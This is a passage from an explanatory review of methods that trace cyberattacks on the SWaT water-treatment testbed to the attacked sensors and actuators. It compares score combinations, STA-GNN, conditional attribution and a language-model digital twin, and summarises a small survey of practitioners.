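Suppose a flow meter has scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and a valve has scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Simply adding the scores ranks the flow meter first, by 0.9 to 0.5. With β = 2.5, the valve's total rises to 1.1 and it ranks first instead.

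The combination beat each of its parts at most times, even when the researchers started from the alarm instead of the true start of the attack. It worked best with β = 2.5 and a wait of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, which most operators could probably accept. Fung and colleagues chose these settings on the same attacks they used for the evaluation, so the benefit may be smaller at a new plant.

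The evaluation also covers only real attacks. *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) likewise removes false alarms before comparing its own method with LIME, SHAP and LEMNA by AvgRank. In a control room, a false alarm would come with a list of suspected sensors and actuators too.

### Attention weights and conditional attribution

STA-GNN gives two clues to the source of an attack: the three variables with the largest errors and the links to which the network gave the most attention. Koistinen and colleagues counted an attack as located if any of its alarms had an attacked device among those three variables. By this standard, the network located 15 of the 20 attacks that triggered an alarm. The count includes attack 30, even though LIT101, an attacked device, appeared only in a second alarm, ten seconds after the attack had ended.

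*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for each attack separately. Its method ranked at least one attacked device among its top three candidates in 14 of the 24 SWaT attacks numbered up to 29. The next table compares its results on five attacks with those of two other detectors.

| Attacked device | Sequence-to-sequence networks | STA-GNN | Conditional attribution, top three |
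|---|---|---|---|
| MV101 (attack 1) | MV101 | No alarm | Missed |
| P102 (attack 2) | MV101, then P102 | FIT601, MV303, MV301 | Found |
| DPIT301 (attack 8) | DPIT301 | FIT601, DPIT301, P602 | Found |
| MV303 (attack 17) | MV301, then MV303 | MV303, FIT601, P602 | Missed |
| P302 (attack 28) | FIT401, AIT504 | Eight other devices | Missed |

Many detectors find attack 28, which lasted ten hours, but none of these three methods identified pump P302 as its target. Closing the pump cut off the water to stage 4, so the abnormal flows and pressures appeared downstream.

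In attack 2, the attacked pump, P102, was missing from STA-GNN's list of suspects but appeared in its attention links. However, the flow meter FIT601 also had strong links to four other devices, and nothing in the graph marked P102 as the cause. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) also uses a graph of the plant, applying it to a SWaT incident in which a falsely low level reading made the first tank overflow. The links in this graph have no direction, so a link alone cannot show which of two devices affected the other.

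### A digital twin with a language model

Woo and colleagues start from the relation between a sensor and the actuators around it. Their digital twin, a software model of the plant's normal behaviour, diagnoses an anomaly in four steps:

1. Cut each sensor's normal readings into windows of 30 records and group them by the positions of the actuators.
2. Describe each window with 13 numbers that capture its level, trend, variability and shape, and store the normal range of each number.
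3. Measure how much the sensor's behaviour changes when an actuator changes position, and ignore actuators that make little difference.
4. Have a language model, GPT-5-mini, turn the ranges into short sentences and compare new readings with them.

The ranges usually determine whether the system raises an alarm, and the language model only explains the result. If the ranges are inconclusive, for example because the combination of actuator positions is new, the language model determines whether to raise an alarm.

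Woo and colleagues work through only one case, which matches attack 1. About four minutes after the valve opened, the level measured by LIT101 was rising in a way that did not fit the normal patterns for either MV101 or P101. The language model listed both as suspects and classed the backup pump P102 as uninformative. This gets around the valve's vanishing residual, because an abnormal level can implicate the valve even when the valve's own reading looks predictable. However, P101 was wrongly suspected, and Woo and colleagues do not report how often the diagnosis is right across all attacks.

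### What practitioners wanted

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, including security engineers and a consultant. The participants saw sample output for a SWaT attack and rated how useful device lists of different lengths would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The percentages give the chance that the attacked device is missing from the list.

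| Devices shown, out of 34 | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

The high error rates roughly match those of residual ranking with an LSTM on SWaT, and the medium ones match those of the combined method. Respondents rated the full list of 34 devices 2.43, higher than any list with a high error rate. They rated the combined method "moderately useful" only when its list had 20 devices. Several respondents complained that existing detectors sent them on "wild goose chases" or gave too little context to trace a cause, and two said that operators would be unlikely to trust a model that was often wrong.

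Seven opinions about hypothetical error rates are weak evidence, and none of the respondents used a list to diagnose an attack as it happened. Koistinen and colleagues judged STA-GNN's explanations themselves, and Woo and colleagues report no trial with operators. Neither study shows whether an operator would find an open valve faster.
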